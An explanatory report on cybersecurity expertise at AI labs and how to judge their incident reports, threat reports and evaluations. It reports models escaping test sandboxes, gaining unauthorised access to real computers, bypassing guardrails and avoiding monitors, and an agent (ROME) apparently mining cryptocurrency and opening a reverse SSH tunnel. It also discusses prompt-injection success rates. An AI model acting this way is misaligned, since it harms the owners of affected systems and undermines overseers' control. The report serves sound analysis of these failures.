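# Cybersecurity expertise inside AI labs and the quality of their security assessments

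## What does a credible security assessment contain, and who can write one?

A security assessment is a published judgement about a cybersecurity matter, such as an organisation's account of a break-in or a security firm's report on attackers. By 2025 AI labs, meaning companies and research groups that train large AI models, were publishing them too. Some covered hacking by the labs' own models, while others covered attacks by their users or failures in the computers on which they test models. Governments, customers and defenders elsewhere act on these assessments, usually without being able to inspect the underlying records. How far they should believe an assessment depends on the evidence in it and on whether the people who wrote it knew how to interpret that evidence.

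### Four kinds of assessment

An incident report, or post-mortem, should explain what happened in a security failure, why it happened, how far it spread and what the organisation has done about it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition of an incident from federal law. The definition covers unlawful threats to information or systems, and also violations of an organisation's own security policies. It does not require a human intruder, so a model that breaks out of its test environment, the computers meant to isolate it, has caused an incident whatever anybody intended. The older *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security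 Agency (CISA) wrote for federal agencies, are narrower. They apply to confirmed malicious activity and leave out incidents that seem purely unintentional. Labs therefore have to adapt some of the guidance to their case.

A threat report describes who attackers are, whom they target and how they work. It draws on threat intelligence, the study of real attackers. When a lab writes one, the attackers are often its own users, so the lab can see what they asked a model to do, but it may not be able to see what then happened on the victim's network.

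In a cyber evaluation, testers measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, often with its safeguards off. The result depends on the tools the model had, the number of attempts it was allowed, and whether the targets had active defenders, and it may change a good deal if those conditions change. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes a similar problem in research on intrusion detection software. One careful comparison ranked an algorithm called random forest first, with 99.9% accuracy against 98% for two types of neural network. Two other careful comparisons each ranked a different type of neural network first. Le argues that differences in the studies' test design were more than enough to explain the gaps between the algorithms.

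The last kind is a claim that a lab's model or staff found flaws in other people's software. The reader needs to know whether each flaw is real, whether an attacker could reach it, and how much damage an attack would do. A demonstration that others can repeat, a list of affected versions and confirmation from the software's maintainers would provide most of this information. A long list of flaws doesn't show how many of them attackers have used. CISA has agencies make this distinction by classifying a system as "susceptible" if it contains a flaw but shows no signs of exploitation, and as "compromised" only once investigators find such signs.

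These kinds of assessment overlap. If the model being tested in a cyber evaluation escapes the test environment, the evaluation becomes a security incident, and the assessment must then describe the breach, not just report a score.

### The jobs and their evidence

The *European Cybersecurity Skills Framework* (2022), published by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes twelve security jobs. The head of security, or chief information security officer, sets policy, negotiates the budget, reports incidents to senior management and makes sure that management has approved the risks the organisation runs. This person works largely from other people's findings and contributes authority, above all the standing to give executives unwelcome news.

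Incident responders investigate alerts, contain breaches and preserve the evidence. The US government's list of their tasks, which CISA publishes, includes determining the causes of network alerts and reporting findings. They work from logs, and DoD Cyber Exchange's *Incident Response*, the US Defense Department's description of the job, lists four sources: individual machines, network traffic, firewalls and intrusion-detection systems. A firewall log may show that a machine connected to an outside address, while only the machine's own log shows which program opened the connection, so the responder has to compare the records. Portland State University's *Incident Response*, a set of course notes, teaches students to collect the most perishable evidence first, starting with the contents of working memory before those of disks. If engineers restart the machines before a responder arrives, some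 of the evidence is permanently lost.

Threat intelligence analysts look at more than a single break-in. They collect evidence from many sources and learn the habits of particular groups over time, which lets them judge whether a new attack resembles an old one. Security testers, of whom penetration testers are the best known, examine an organisation's own systems. CISA's definition of a related role, vulnerability analyst, includes finding departures from approved configurations and measuring how well layers of defence hold up against known vulnerabilities. Vulnerability researchers look for vulnerabilities nobody has yet recorded by reading source code and crash records and studying how programs behave when given strange input.

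Two jobs central to an AI lab are not among ENISA's twelve. Machine-learning researchers design and train models, and are used to reading scores, training curves and averages over many runs. Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend, and much of their evidence is transcripts, the records of what a model wrote, reasoned and did during a run. An incident responder would have little practice in judging whether a model's written reasoning reflects the real source of its actions. An alignment researcher may read in a transcript that a command succeeded and not think to ask for the log of the machine that received it.

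Le describes how accuracy scores dominate machine-learning research, whereas studies of incident response measure coordination, speed and what the organisation learned. Someone trained in only one of these fields has little basis for noticing when its methods don't suit the problem. People from both fields therefore need to review any account of an incident involving a model, and the incident responder needs to be involved early.

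Nelson and colleagues note that incident handlers may be employees, contractors or outsiders called in when needed, and that lawyers, engineers, press officers and the owners of the affected systems all have a part in the response. A lab with no responders of its own can still produce a sound report if it brings in outside responders and gives them access to the logs.

### A checklist for incident reports

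In 2025, NIST replaced its 2012 handbook with a text that omits most of the detailed instructions, because NIST judged that the details now change too fast for a fixed document. CISA's playbooks follow the 2012 version and are still useful for those details. Most of the list below comes from the 2025 NIST text and the CISA playbooks, but items 7 and 9 come from research practice.

1. A dated timeline. Investigators should establish the sequence of events and the systems involved in each, according to Nelson and colleagues. The dates of detection and response belong here as well, since the delay before detection is itself a finding.
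2. The number of incidents, and the extent of each. Nelson and colleagues call this one of the hardest parts of the work. They advise searching other likely targets as well as the systems known to be involved, because a superficial search can leave an intrusion running somewhere else. A report of a single incident should state where its authors looked for more.
3. The affected parties. Laws and contracts often oblige an organisation to notify them. A public account should make clear who lost what, or at least how many did, and whether they know.
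4. The root cause, meaning the underlying failure without which the incident would not have happened. CISA also asks for the conditions that enabled the intruder to operate. If somebody got in with a stolen password, the theft begins the story, but the root cause may be a design that let one password open the whole network.
5. Evidence that excludes other causes. Suspicious activity may turn out to be an administrator updating software from a distance, an example CISA gives when it tells agencies to rule out authorised work.
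6. Indicators of compromise, such as a file fingerprint or a server address, by which others can check whether the same attacker reached them. CISA warns that addresses go stale quickly because attackers change their equipment. Patterns of behaviour are harder to check for but stay useful longer.
7. Confidence levels. Le labels findings as strong, moderate or limited and defines each label: "strong", for instance, requires several independent studies that agree and a method open to checking. An incident report can make similar distinctions. Logs might settle how an intruder got in and leave the motive a guess.
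8. Remedies with owners. Portland State University teaches that each action after an incident should be specific, assigned to someone and bound to a date.
9. Claims that an outsider could show to be false. Le asks researchers to report the conditions under which a result would not hold. Compare "no customer data left our network in June, and our firewall logs for June are complete" with "we found no evidence of customer impact". A leaked file could refute the first. The second stays true even if nobody looked.

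The guidance covers how organisations work internally, and a lab may have good reasons to leave some listed items out of a public report. Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to restrict access to incident records, which can contain details of exploitable flaws or of individual users. A missing item does not prove that the investigation was poor, but it weakens every conclusion that rests on it. A lab can limit this problem by stating what it has left out and why, or by letting an independent reviewer see the withheld material.

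A threat report shares most of these items: the timeline, the number and identity of the victims, the indicators, the confidence levels and the refutable claims. Item 5 differs because the alternative to rule out is usually another attacker, so the report has to explain how the attacker was identified. Root cause and remedies matter less, unless the lab's own product was used in the attack and readers want to know why the lab's monitoring did not stop it sooner. Mike Bell, the founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, named another item, outside corroboration, in SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, a commentary on the AI lab Anthropic's November 2025 report of an espionage campaign. He said that practitioners look for statements from victims, agreement from government agencies and validation by independent researchers, but that these take time and their absence on the first day does not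 make a claim wrong.

### Failure rates and complete fixes

Even with all nine items, specialists in AI safety and in security engineering may disagree about whether a problem is resolved. The technology blogger Alderson, writing after AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, attributes the disagreement to the two fields' methods. To stop a model from doing harm, safety researchers mainly use classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests, and train the model itself to refuse. Both methods sometimes fail, and making them stricter blocks more legitimate requests. Security engineers expect the fix for a known flaw to work every time, though they do not expect a whole system to be perfectly secure. Alderson's example is SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an ordinary input field. If a patch stopped 99.99%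 of such attempts, engineers would still consider the flaw open.

The two standards conflict over prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that the lab had "largely solved" the threat in practice, and cited a benchmark. Alderson points out that attacks in that benchmark still succeeded 2% of the time against the best model, Claude Opus 5, when the attacker had 15 attempts. Alderson converts this to about one success in 500 attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, then 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.02, which gives *p* ≈ 0.00135, or about one success in 740 attempts, slightly fewer than Alderson estimates. On the same assumption, an attacker who automates 5,000 attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts resemble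 one another and some targets may resist them all, but it shows why a security engineer would not consider the threat solved at a 2% success rate.

The best argument for the engineer's standard is that attackers, unlike chance, repeat what nearly worked, automate it and share it, so a low failure rate only determines how much effort an attack takes. Security engineers have acted on far smaller risks than this one. Alderson recalls an attack on the AES encryption standard that needed hundreds of millions of measurements and still led manufacturers to change their hardware.

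The best argument for the safety outlook is that a complete fix may not exist. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list the possible inputs in advance, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. If perfection were required, a developer would have to either release nothing or promise too much. A measured failure rate lets the developer compare versions and see where another barrier would help, and it gives decision-makers something definite to accept or reject. Security teams also reason this way when they have to. Nelson and colleagues list accepting a risk among the four proper responses to it, and they advise tuning monitoring tools until false alarms and missed detections fall to acceptable levels.

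Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different things. Failure rates suit the behaviour of a model, whereas network rules, passwords and permissions can often be fixed completely, and a lab that settles for less has chosen to. The distinction matters most in a test environment, where a capable model may try many routes over thousands of runs and will eventually get through a gap that opens only rarely. When a lab lists its remedies after an incident, the reader should check whether each one closes the hole or only makes it harder to use. If it only makes the hole harder to use, the reader should also check how many attempts the lab used to measure the improvement.

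## Do AI labs employ security specialists, and what do those people do?

Anthropic has had a head of security since 2023, recruits incident responders, and runs two separate groups that study attackers. It has published much less about how many specialists it employs, how experienced they are, and whether it consults them when a problem comes from a model instead of an intruder. This had become a pressing question by September 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes of worrying behaviour by their own models.

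### The people who defend Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's first chief information security officer, joined the company in April 2023 after more than a decade at Google, according to his Databricks conference biography. At Google, he led security for the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser and worked on defence against advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced attackers who break into a network and stay there. His responsibilities at Anthropic have included detection and response, compliance, physical security, security engineering and IT.

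Anthropic later hired Vitaly Gudanets as head of security and kept Clinton as deputy. Hill reports in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* that Gudanets had held the same post at Netflix for nearly four years and before that had risen to vice president of security engineering at Google. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that the security researcher Elad Beber had recently found bugs in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that let him read sensitive files and escape the tool's sandbox. At the time of the hire, Anthropic was also recruiting incident responders, cloud security architects, and specialists in containers and virtual machines, two common ways of isolating software.

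Both men have long records in defending large companies, so Anthropic has security experience at the top. It is less clear how much authority they have. When Rahul Patil became chief technology officer, Anthropic announced that he would oversee security along with product, compute, infrastructure, inference and data science. If the head of security reports to Patil, the security team has a senior ally who can quickly assign engineers to its work. But Patil is also responsible for the products and compute that acting on a security warning might interrupt.

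The Detection & Response team handles alerts and breaches. Anthropic has advertised for someone to lead its incident response, which covers everything from outside attacks to insider threats, at every layer of the company's technology. The work includes an on-call rota and building investigation tools, possibly with language models. These duties closely match ENISA's description of an incident responder. Anthropic has also advertised for an *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence* to run internal investigations through technical analysis and sensitive interviews.

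Insider investigation may be the closest match to investigating a misbehaving model. Like an employee, a model working inside a lab starts with valid permissions, so an investigator has to compare what it was allowed to do with what it did. Interviewing, the other half of the job, transfers less well because a model's explanation of its own conduct may not describe what caused it.

### Two groups that track attackers

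Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credits the work it describes to Threat Intelligence, "a dedicated team" that investigates real cases of misuse. The team is part of Safeguards, which works to prevent harmful use of Anthropic's models. In mid-September 2025 it detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. The investigators used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to analyse much of the data. Security practitioners later disputed parts of the report. The report gives neither the size of the team nor the names of its members, so outsiders cannot look up their previous investigations.

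Anthropic's *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator*, a job advertisement for this team, describes the work as detecting, investigating and disrupting the use of Anthropic's systems for malicious cyber operations. People in this job therefore investigate Anthropic's users.

A separate threat intelligence team within Detection & Response studies attackers who might target Anthropic itself. Anthropic described it as a "small, high-leverage team" when advertising a senior post there. The person hired would track the groups most likely to attack an AI lab and work with detection engineers and incident responders to turn raw indicators into working defences.

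The Safeguards team can read what a user asked Claude to do, while the Detection & Response group works with traces of attacks on AI labs. Neither job obviously covers a case where Anthropic's own model breaks into somebody else's computer during a test, because the attacker is not a user and Anthropic is not the victim. Unless the company has decided in advance who takes charge, the researchers running the test may end up investigating the break-in themselves.

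The Safeguards team's published work is better evidence of its skills than any job advertisement. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, investigators tracked a Russian espionage actor that had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They gave other defenders a good deal to check by naming the actor's malware, including indicators of compromise, and citing a July 2026 Microsoft report that described the same method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi. They also found their attribution consistent with public reporting that linked the actor to a known group, Midnight Blizzard.

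The team also took some care over what it could not confirm. In a case of data theft and extortion, it wrote only that the criminals "claimed" they could control the charging current of an energy company's electric-vehicle chargers.

However, the cases cover seven areas, extending well beyond network intrusion: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. A specialist in propaganda or biology may be essential to this team but have no experience reading firewall logs, so even a published headcount would not show how many members could investigate a break-in.

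### The people who test models for hacking ability

Anthropic's researchers, including its Frontier Red Team, run cyber evaluations, and the company also has outside organisations run them. The testers need to know enough about hacking to set realistic tasks and recognise a real success. The test environment must also be sealed, which is a job for a security engineer.

That second kind of work failed in 2026. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment had left internet access open. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on the configuration of that environment when it needed several layers of defence.

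Outside experts thought the mistake was ordinary. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Aviv Nahum, head of Above Security, called the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI "preventable security mistakes" and rejected the idea of an "autonomous rebellion". Ram Varadarajan, head of Acalvio, said that if safety testing depends entirely on the test environment staying secure, then the environment is the vulnerability. Both run companies that sell security, so they have a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but Anthropic's account of the open connection supports it. A network engineer who checked the outbound connections before the first run would probably have helped more than a skilled investigator who arrived afterwards.

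The table sets out how Anthropic divides the three kinds of work.

| | Staff who defend the company | Staff who track attackers | Staff who test models' hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they work | Security organisation, including Detection & Response | Threat Intelligence, within Safeguards; a separate function within Detection & Response | Frontier Red Team and other researchers; outside evaluators |
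| What they do | Investigate alerts, contain breaches, restrict access, investigate insiders | Study misuse of Claude; study groups that may attack Anthropic | Set hacking tasks, run them many times, judge the results |
| Evidence they mainly use | Logs from machines, accounts and networks | Records of Claude's use; indicators and reports about attackers | Scores and transcripts |

### Other labs, and what silence means

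Other labs may divide the work differently. Google has owned Mandiant, a firm that investigates breaches for other organisations, since 2022. Google DeepMind therefore has experienced incident responders in the same corporate group, though outsiders can't tell from this alone whether DeepMind calls on them when one of its models misbehaves. OpenAI has published reports on malicious use of its models since 2024, which requires investigators similar to those on Anthropic's Safeguards team. Meta has published CyberSecEval, a series of tests that cover models' ability to help with cyberattacks, so it has employed people who can build cyber evaluations. These facts don't show how many security specialists each lab employs.

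Alibaba almost certainly employs security staff for its large cloud business, but they may have no role in examining what its models do. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese labs Moonshot and DeepSeek have no comparable cloud business to borrow staff from. They might still employ good incident responders, or hire them from outside when needed, without saying so.

Companies have good reasons to say little about their security staff. An attacker could use a public list of incident responders to choose whom to deceive first, and a description of the monitoring team might reveal the hours or systems it doesn't cover. Job advertisements can make a security team look larger or smaller than it is, because a company may never fill an advertised post and usually removes the advertisement if it does. A stable, fully staffed team could therefore be less visible to the public than one that is struggling to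 recruit.

### The 150 product engineers

In a post on August 31, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This is the largest staffing figure Anthropic has given, and these engineers were not security specialists. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features.

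Anthropic's company-wide push, to which it seconded 150 engineers, started in early April, according to its post. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. Many of the engineers had therefore probably returned to their products by the time the public learned of them. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* wrongly listed the secondment among the company's changes after the July incidents, saying it "is seconding" engineers.

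Anthropic gives three reasons for its security push: its Mythos model had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls and monitoring could not handle, and it was adding infrastructure very quickly. Its engineers and security team reduced how many people and automated accounts had standing access to customer data or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also set computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, made internal services verify one another's identity, retired old systems, and extended the monitoring of individual machines.

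This is valuable work, and product engineers are well suited to much of it because they know the services they are changing. They can also fix most of these problems completely. The extra monitoring should help future investigators too, by giving them logs that would not otherwise exist.

Spending a few months tightening permissions does not turn a product engineer into an investigator, because it gives little practice in deciding whether a gap in the logs is a fault or a sign that someone deleted them. As an example of what employers look for, one advertisement on the job site Inference Jobs, for an incident manager in a detection and response team, required at least seven years in incident management, security operations or technical programme management, much of it close to security incidents. Candidates also needed to have led or built a response programme, and to have got other teams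 to carry out repairs after a post-mortem.

Anthropic writes that the effort also overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", which is where the trouble occurred. More staff could not help much with an area that the effort did not cover. Anthropic did watch some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic says that the incidents reflect "a failure of operational security", but also that its internal security posture did not contribute to them. These statements are hard to reconcile, though they can both be true if "internal" means Anthropic's own network, since the tests ran on the systems of an outside firm, which ITPro identifies as the Israeli start-up Irregular. However, Anthropic supplied a model with reduced safeguards, and a security department could reasonably be expected to check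 how the firm would contain it. Anthropic's defence of its internal security, read this way, does not cover that responsibility.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026) reported on September 26, in the Axios article *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. An incident here meant a case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. This is a much broader category than a breach, so the figure does not imply tens of thousands of breaches.

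The examples include escaping a sandbox, hijacking a website, bypassing guardrails, trying to avoid monitors, creating message boards, and self-prompting (a model writing its own instructions). Some of these are serious intrusions, and others might be harmless. The total includes both failed and successful attempts, from internal tests and the real world. In some tests, the labs were deliberately trying to make models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

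All of this comes from unnamed sources, who also told Mills that the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands. Mills doesn't divide the figure between the two companies, so readers can't tell from it which has the greater problem. They also can't tell how many separate failures were involved, since one open network connection could produce hundreds of incidents if a lab ran the same test hundreds of times.

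NIST's definition of an incident would cover some of these cases but not necessarily all. A model that breaks a lab's access rules has caused a security incident, but one that writes itself an odd instruction and never acts on it may only be of interest to alignment researchers. Someone who knows both security and alignment has to decide which cases are which.

One published rate helps explain why the numbers are so large. Mills cites Anthropic's documentation for its Opus 5.5 model, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic designed those tests so that the model could not complete the task without escaping, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary use. But the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even rare behaviour produces many cases.

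If such a list contained 20,000 incidents and a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each, the review would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of work for one person. If 1% of the incidents then needed an 80-hour investigation, those 200 investigations would take another 16,000 hours, or more than nine years of work for one person. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that the few serious cases can take up most of the time even when 99% turn out to be minor. Ten extra reviewers could finish the first stage in a few months, but the second stage needs people who can reconstruct an intrusion, and they are harder to find at short notice.

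Automation can shorten the first stage, and it is necessary because of the volume of data and the speed of the models. Anthropic has built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The benefit depends partly on whether that human can tell a serious alert from a trivial one.

Anthropic had already run short of human reviewers in a related area. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on, faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged, and problems began to arise faster than the company could fix them. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for various faults. It also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated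 warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. These reviewers were checking the quality of training tasks, not investigating break-ins, but a security team with too many alerts can make the same mistake.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also acknowledged delays, saying that the company's continuing review had "not been as fast as we would have liked", according to Mills. The cause could be too few investigators, but it could equally be missing logs, a growing number of cases or difficulty contacting the affected organisations. OpenAI and outside researchers had recently disclosed that the company's agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. In each such case, people outside the lab need to know what happened to their data or systems.

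Comparisons of security incidents between labs will stay unreliable until the labs count incidents in the same way. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the industry has no standard way to report security failures by AI agents. A coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and the security firm CrowdStrike, has proposed a framework under which members would disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records of them. Without a shared standard of this kind, a lab that searches its transcripts thoroughly will report more incidents than one that hardly looks, and may appear less safe as a result.

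### Outside ratings and headcounts

Outsiders have measured AI companies' security in at least one way that doesn't depend on what the companies say. For its *Exposure Report*, the security company Wiz searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, for secrets belonging to 50 leading AI companies. It found that 65% of them had leaked verified secrets, such as passwords or the keys that let a program use a private service. Many of these secrets were in places that most scanners never check, including deleted copies of projects.

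This result suggests that basic mistakes are common in the industry and that some could have exposed training data or private models. It does not measure any particular lab's security. A company counts as having leaked whether it exposed one minor key or a hundred important ones, and the percentage alone does not show whether AI companies do worse than other software companies. Wiz also sells security products, so it has a reason to publicise such leaks. A scan for exposed passwords tests how carefully engineers handle code, not how well a response team investigates a breach.

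Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing severe risks, set a security standard meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would require roughly 5–10% of employees to work in security or "security-adjacent" jobs. At a hypothetical company of 3,000 people, that would be 150 to 300 employees. At the low end of that range, the temporary transfer of 150 product engineers would have equaled the entire permanent security staff in size.

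The percentage is weak evidence of how many investigators a company employs. "Security-adjacent" could include a compliance officer or an engineer who manages passwords, and a company could reach 10% with a handful of incident responders. Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with a new version on February 24, 2026, so the 2025 figure may not reflect its current plans.

Stock market rules may eventually require Anthropic to disclose more about its security staff. On October 26, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which begins the process of selling its shares to the public. Companies listed in the United States must describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks, including the relevant expertise of the managers responsible. Once listed, Anthropic would have to describe its security leaders' qualifications and would face legal consequences for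 false statements. It would not have to disclose how many experienced incident responders it has, whether they review incidents caused by models, or whether they can stop a test without a researcher's consent.

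## What can go wrong when AI researchers interpret security alerts themselves?

AI researchers who investigate a security alert may blame the model because the model's records are the ones they know how to read. If an intruder or a malicious program caused the alert, they will retrain the model and leave the threat in place. A team may also mistake a misbehaving model for a break-in, change all its passwords, and see the same alerts a week later.

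The case of ROME shows how hard it can be to tell these causes apart. ROME is an agent, a model that can run commands and use other tools, and teams affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained it mainly for programming tasks. In their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), they wrote that an agent had mined cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer without being told to. They may be right, but they published too little evidence for others to check, and a later statement gave a different account.

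### The alerts

ROME learned partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Each attempt, or episode, was supposed to stay inside a sandbox where the agent could install software and run code. Section 3.1.4 of *Let It Flow* reports that early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. The violations included attempts to probe or reach the internal network, and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

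The team first suspected an ordinary incident, such as a badly configured rule for outbound traffic or an outside attacker. This was sensible because criminals had been mining cryptocurrency on other people's Alibaba Cloud machines for years. The security company Trend Micro linked samples of mining software to campaigns against these machines. ITPro's *Alibaba ECS instances targeted in new cryptojacking campaign* describes how the attackers tried to remove the security program that Alibaba installs on each machine. The security research group Cisco Talos found that scripts from a criminal group called TeamTNT could also disable that kind of program.

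The team changed its mind after noticing that the violations returned intermittently over several runs, with no clear pattern in time, and after comparing the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model logs for those episodes, the researchers saw the agent starting the tool calls that led to the traffic.

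The team called a reverse SSH tunnel the "most striking instance". SSH is a standard way to log in to a remote computer. Firewalls usually block outsiders from connecting in, but in a reverse tunnel the inside machine connects out, and the outside machine can then send commands back over the same connection. The team also found cryptocurrency mining on GPUs it had set aside for its own work.

### The authors' case

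The researchers had more evidence than the match in timing. They started from the conventional explanation and dropped it only when the alerts continued. The firewall and the training records were separate sources, so a single faulty log is unlikely to have produced the match. An intruder's mining program would normally run continuously, because its owner earns nothing while it is idle, so it would also have set off alerts between episodes.

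Most importantly, the researchers had the model logs. If the logs show that the model wrote the command for a tunnel, there is little need to look for another cause. The researchers also probably didn't invent the story for publicity, since it embarrassed the company and they put it in the middle of a long technical report, where few people noticed it for two months.

The paper's weakness is its description of the logs. It states that the agent initiated "the relevant tool calls and code-execution steps that led to these network actions". This would be true if the agent downloaded a mining program and started it, but also if the agent installed an ordinary-looking software package for its task and a script hidden in the package started the miner. Section 3.1.4 includes no log, command or count of episodes from which readers could determine which happened.

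### Rival explanations

The table sets out four explanations and the evidence that would support each of them.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What *Let It Flow* supplies |
|---|---|---|
| An outside intruder, or an employee mining in secret | Unexplained logins; mining while no agent is running; a payment address known from other attacks | A timing match, which counts against a miner that runs continuously; no login records or addresses |
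| Malicious code in a package the agent installed | Process records showing that the package started the miner; the same traffic when a person installs the package without any model | No package list or process records |
| A task that asked for such actions | The full task instructions, and any files or web pages the agent read | A statement that the prompts did not request tunnelling or mining; no prompts |
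| The agent's own initiative | A transcript in which the model writes the commands and nothing it has read suggests them | A statement that the agent initiated the tool calls; no transcript |

Malicious packages deserve more attention than the team gave them. The team drew programming tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories and had software agents work out which packages each task needed. This process can easily bring in code that nobody on the team has read. The team knew of the danger in general. When it later built training data to discourage unsafe behaviour, it planted malicious files and vulnerable dependencies in repositories.

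Attackers have used malicious packages elsewhere. A summary on daily.dev of research by the security firm Aikido describes a backdoor in two public package collections that opened reverse tunnels and exposed SSH, much like the connection the ROME team found. The security vendor GajShield describes malicious packages that imitated Alibaba's internal tools, but these date from March and April 2026, too late to explain the ROME alerts. *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports a warning from China's cybersecurity agency that malicious "skills", which are add-ons for AI tools, could trick users into running mining software. An investigator should therefore have ruled out a malicious package, though none of these reports shows that one caused the ROME alerts.

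The outside address could have helped show whether the agent opened the tunnel on its own, because a tunnel works only if the computer at the far end accepts the connection. The agent could have found a public tunnelling service without help, but if the address belonged to a server that criminals had used before, an intruder or a malicious package would be far more likely. The mining program's payment address could give a similar clue, because somebody has to receive the coins. Publishing both addresses would also have given other defenders indicators of compromise, which are on the checklist for incident reports.

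Clean login records do not rule out an intruder. Sangfor's *The Parasite in the Server Room* describes a cryptomining campaign on companies' Linux machines that also destroyed audit evidence. Investigators therefore need log copies that an intruder on the affected machine could not alter.

With fairly little effort, they could also have replayed the agent's recorded commands in a fresh, sealed sandbox with no model attached and watched which program tried to connect to the outside. If mining had begun after a routine installation, the package would have been the cause. They could then have given the agent the same task with packages they had checked. If it had written the mining commands again, the case against the agent would have been much stronger.

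### Why matching times prove little

Malicious code in a package runs only when something installs or loads the package. If the agent does that in only some episodes, the traffic will appear in exactly those episodes. It will also look intermittent, because only some tasks need the package. Both observations that changed the team's mind are therefore just as likely with a malicious package as with a misbehaving agent.

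An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that an investigator begins with odds of 1 to 20 that the agent acted on its own initiative, against all other explanations together. Bayes' rule says how new evidence should change these odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the agent did it ÷ probability of the evidence if it did not)

If the timing match is five times as likely when the agent is responsible, the odds rise to 1 to 4. The investigator then finds a logged command from the model that downloads and starts a mining program. If such a command is 50 times as likely to appear when the agent is responsible, the odds become 12.5 to 1, or a probability of about 93%.

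If the only serious alternative is a bad package, the timing match is equally likely either way, so its factor is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 20. The logged command raises them to 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%. The investigator should still favour the agent as the explanation, but would be wrong almost three times in ten.

The factor of 5 could come from a mixture of alternative explanations. Suppose that, of the 20 parts against the agent, 16 belong to causes unrelated to the agent's schedule, such as an intruder who mines all night, and 4 belong to packages that run only when the agent does. If the timing match rules out the 16 parts completely, the remaining odds are 1 to 4. All the remaining doubt then concerns packages, and comparing more timestamps won't reduce it.

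The factor of 50 also depends on what the log contains. If the agent's command installed a package, it would be close to 1. The researchers may have seen a log that justified a factor of 50 or more, but readers have only a one-sentence description of it and should use a smaller factor.

The starting odds are higher now than when the paper was written. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computers, which made it more plausible that an agent would do such things unprompted. With starting odds of 1 to 2, a timing factor of 1 and the same logged command, the result would be 25 to 1. Later cases can make the ROME claim more believable, but they can't show what happened on Alibaba's servers.

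### A later account and further doubts

In March 2026, after the story had spread, an X account called FutureLab2025 posted an explanation that readers took to come from Alibaba. According to the post, the model was auditing a server's security and investigating abnormal processor use, then went beyond its instructions and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario". The post also said that this happened in a strictly isolated sandbox and affected nothing outside it.

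If this is accurate, mining was relevant to the task, although the instructions did not include it. Building a fake miner for a security exercise would still be unauthorised, and a lab would want to prevent it, but the model would have misjudged the limits of its task rather than tried to acquire money.

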